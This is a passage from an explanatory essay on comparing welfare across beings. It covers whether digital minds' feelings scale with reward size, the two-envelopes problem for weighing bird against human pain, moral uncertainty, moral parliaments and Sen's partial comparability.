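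Some comparisons would be easier among digital minds than among animals. If a program has feelings, an exact copy in the same state should have the same feelings, and running it a thousand times faster should fit a thousand hours of experience into one hour. Harsanyi's assumption is as safe here as it could be, at least if the feelings depend only on the computation. But even if we knew that two programs were equally happy, we still wouldn't know how their happiness compares with a human's.

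We also can't measure the strength of a program's pleasures by the size of its rewards. If a programmer multiplied every reward by 1,000, the same course of action would still have the highest total, and it would be strange if that change alone made the program's pleasures a thousand times as great. Because the program shares no evolutionary history with us and may have nothing like a nervous system, observers would need a theory of which features of a computation make a feeling strong, and there is no agreed theory of this.

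### The two-envelopes problem

Even if researchers can state probabilities for how much an animal feels, there is a difficulty in averaging them. Suppose we think a bird's pain from an injury is equally likely to be as intense as a human's from the same injury or a hundredth as intense. In units of human pain, the bird's pain averages

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.505.$$

But we could use the bird's pain as the unit. A human's pain is then equally likely to be 1 or 100 units, which averages 50.5, so the bird's pain is 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a human's. Suppose we can spare either ten birds or one person. In human units, sparing the birds prevents an average of 5.05 units of pain and sparing the person prevents 1. In bird units, the figures are 10 and 50.5, so sparing the person now looks better, though our beliefs are the same in both calculations.

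The problem gets its name from a puzzle about money. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as a fixed unit. If the envelopes hold £10 and £20, your amount is £20 when the other holds half as much and £10 when it holds twice as much, so swapping is equally likely to lose or gain you £10.

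Something similar happens with the bird. Using human pain as the unit assumes that a human's pain is just as intense whichever view of birds is right. Using bird pain assumes that the bird's is, so that a human's pain must be 100 times as intense on one view as on the other. Let *k* be the intensity of the human's pain if the bird feels a hundredth as much, divided by its intensity if they feel the same. Then

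$$\frac{\text{average bird pain}}{\text{average human pain}} = \frac{1 + 0.01k}{1 + k}.$$

The answer is 0.505 if *k* is 1, 0.1 if *k* is 10, and about 0.02 if *k* is 100. The probabilities about the bird don't determine *k*, so we need some other reason to choose its value.

Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we have decided that happiness is the number of nerve cells firing per second in certain parts of the brain. We have counted them in humans but not in elephants, and we think two elephants are equally likely to have half as much happiness as one human or twice as much. We know the human's figure, so we can call it 1, and the two elephants' expected happiness is then 1.25. Using elephants as the unit gives the wrong answer because it ignores what we know about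 humans.

According to the essay, there is no such solution when the uncertainty is moral. Suppose we know everything about both brains but can't decide whether bigger brains should count for more. On one view, helping two elephants is worth half as much as helping a human, and on the other, twice as much. Multiplying either view's utility function by 1,000 wouldn't change what that view recommends, but it can change which option has the higher average utility across the two views. The two views are in the same position as Ana and Ben, so the two-envelopes problem is the problem of interpersonal comparison in another form.

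### Fixing the unit

The most natural way to fix the unit is to start from human experience, such as the pain of stubbing your toe, which you know firsthand. If you learned that a bird feels much less than you had supposed, you would conclude that birds suffer less, not that your toe had hurt more. So *k* should be 1, and the bird's pain averages 0.505 of yours. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller, 2024) considers whether the problem affects Rethink Priorities' estimates, which also take humans as the standard.

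An intelligent bird could use the same argument to fix the unit by its own pain, and would conclude that a human's pain averages 50.5 times its own. The bird and the human can reasonably disagree, because each is directly acquainted with a different experience and so has different evidence. Neither has a way to place both experiences on one scale. If they could learn how many units of bird pain make up a unit of human pain, they could convert one estimate into the other and would no longer disagree.

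Fixing the unit by human experience therefore seems right for most factual uncertainty about animals, though there are exceptions. Some people have suggested that one brain might contain several subjects who each feel pain. If so, and if large brains contained more of them, you might learn that your own brain contained more pain than you had noticed, and *k* would be greater than 1. Rethink Priorities isn't convinced by such proposals.

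The solution works less well for moral uncertainty, because it is often unclear which human experience to hold fixed. Reducing Suffering describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies painfully of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian might value his happiness at 10 and his suffering at −1. Someone who gives more weight to suffering thinks his suffering outweighs his happiness by ten to one. If we fix his happiness at 10 on both views, his suffering is −100 on the second, and his life averages −40.5 when we think each view equally likely. If we instead fix his suffering at −1 on both views, his happiness is only 0.1 on the second, and his life averages about 4. This problem arises even though Jim is human and we know all the facts about how he felt.

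The zero-one rule would give an answer here too, but Reducing Suffering points out an awkward consequence. Suppose someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or that of every animal on Earth. She can move her own welfare much closer to its maximum than she can all animals' welfare, so under the rule she should usually act selfishly. The essay favors a moral parliament, in which factions representing each view bargain with one another. If one faction thinks birds count as much as people and another thinks they count for a hundredth as much, they could split a charity's budget without agreeing on a unit. This works well for budgets but helps less with a decision that can't be divided.

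We can sometimes compare options without an exact unit. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that partial comparability is often enough, because one option may be better at every reasonable rate of exchange between people. If a bird's pain is worth somewhere between 0.01 and 1 of a human's, sparing more than 100 birds is better than sparing one person at every rate in the range, and sparing two people is better than sparing one bird. But sparing ten birds is better than sparing one person only if the rate is above 0.1. An official choosing between them would still have to pick a rate, or accept that either choice is permissible.
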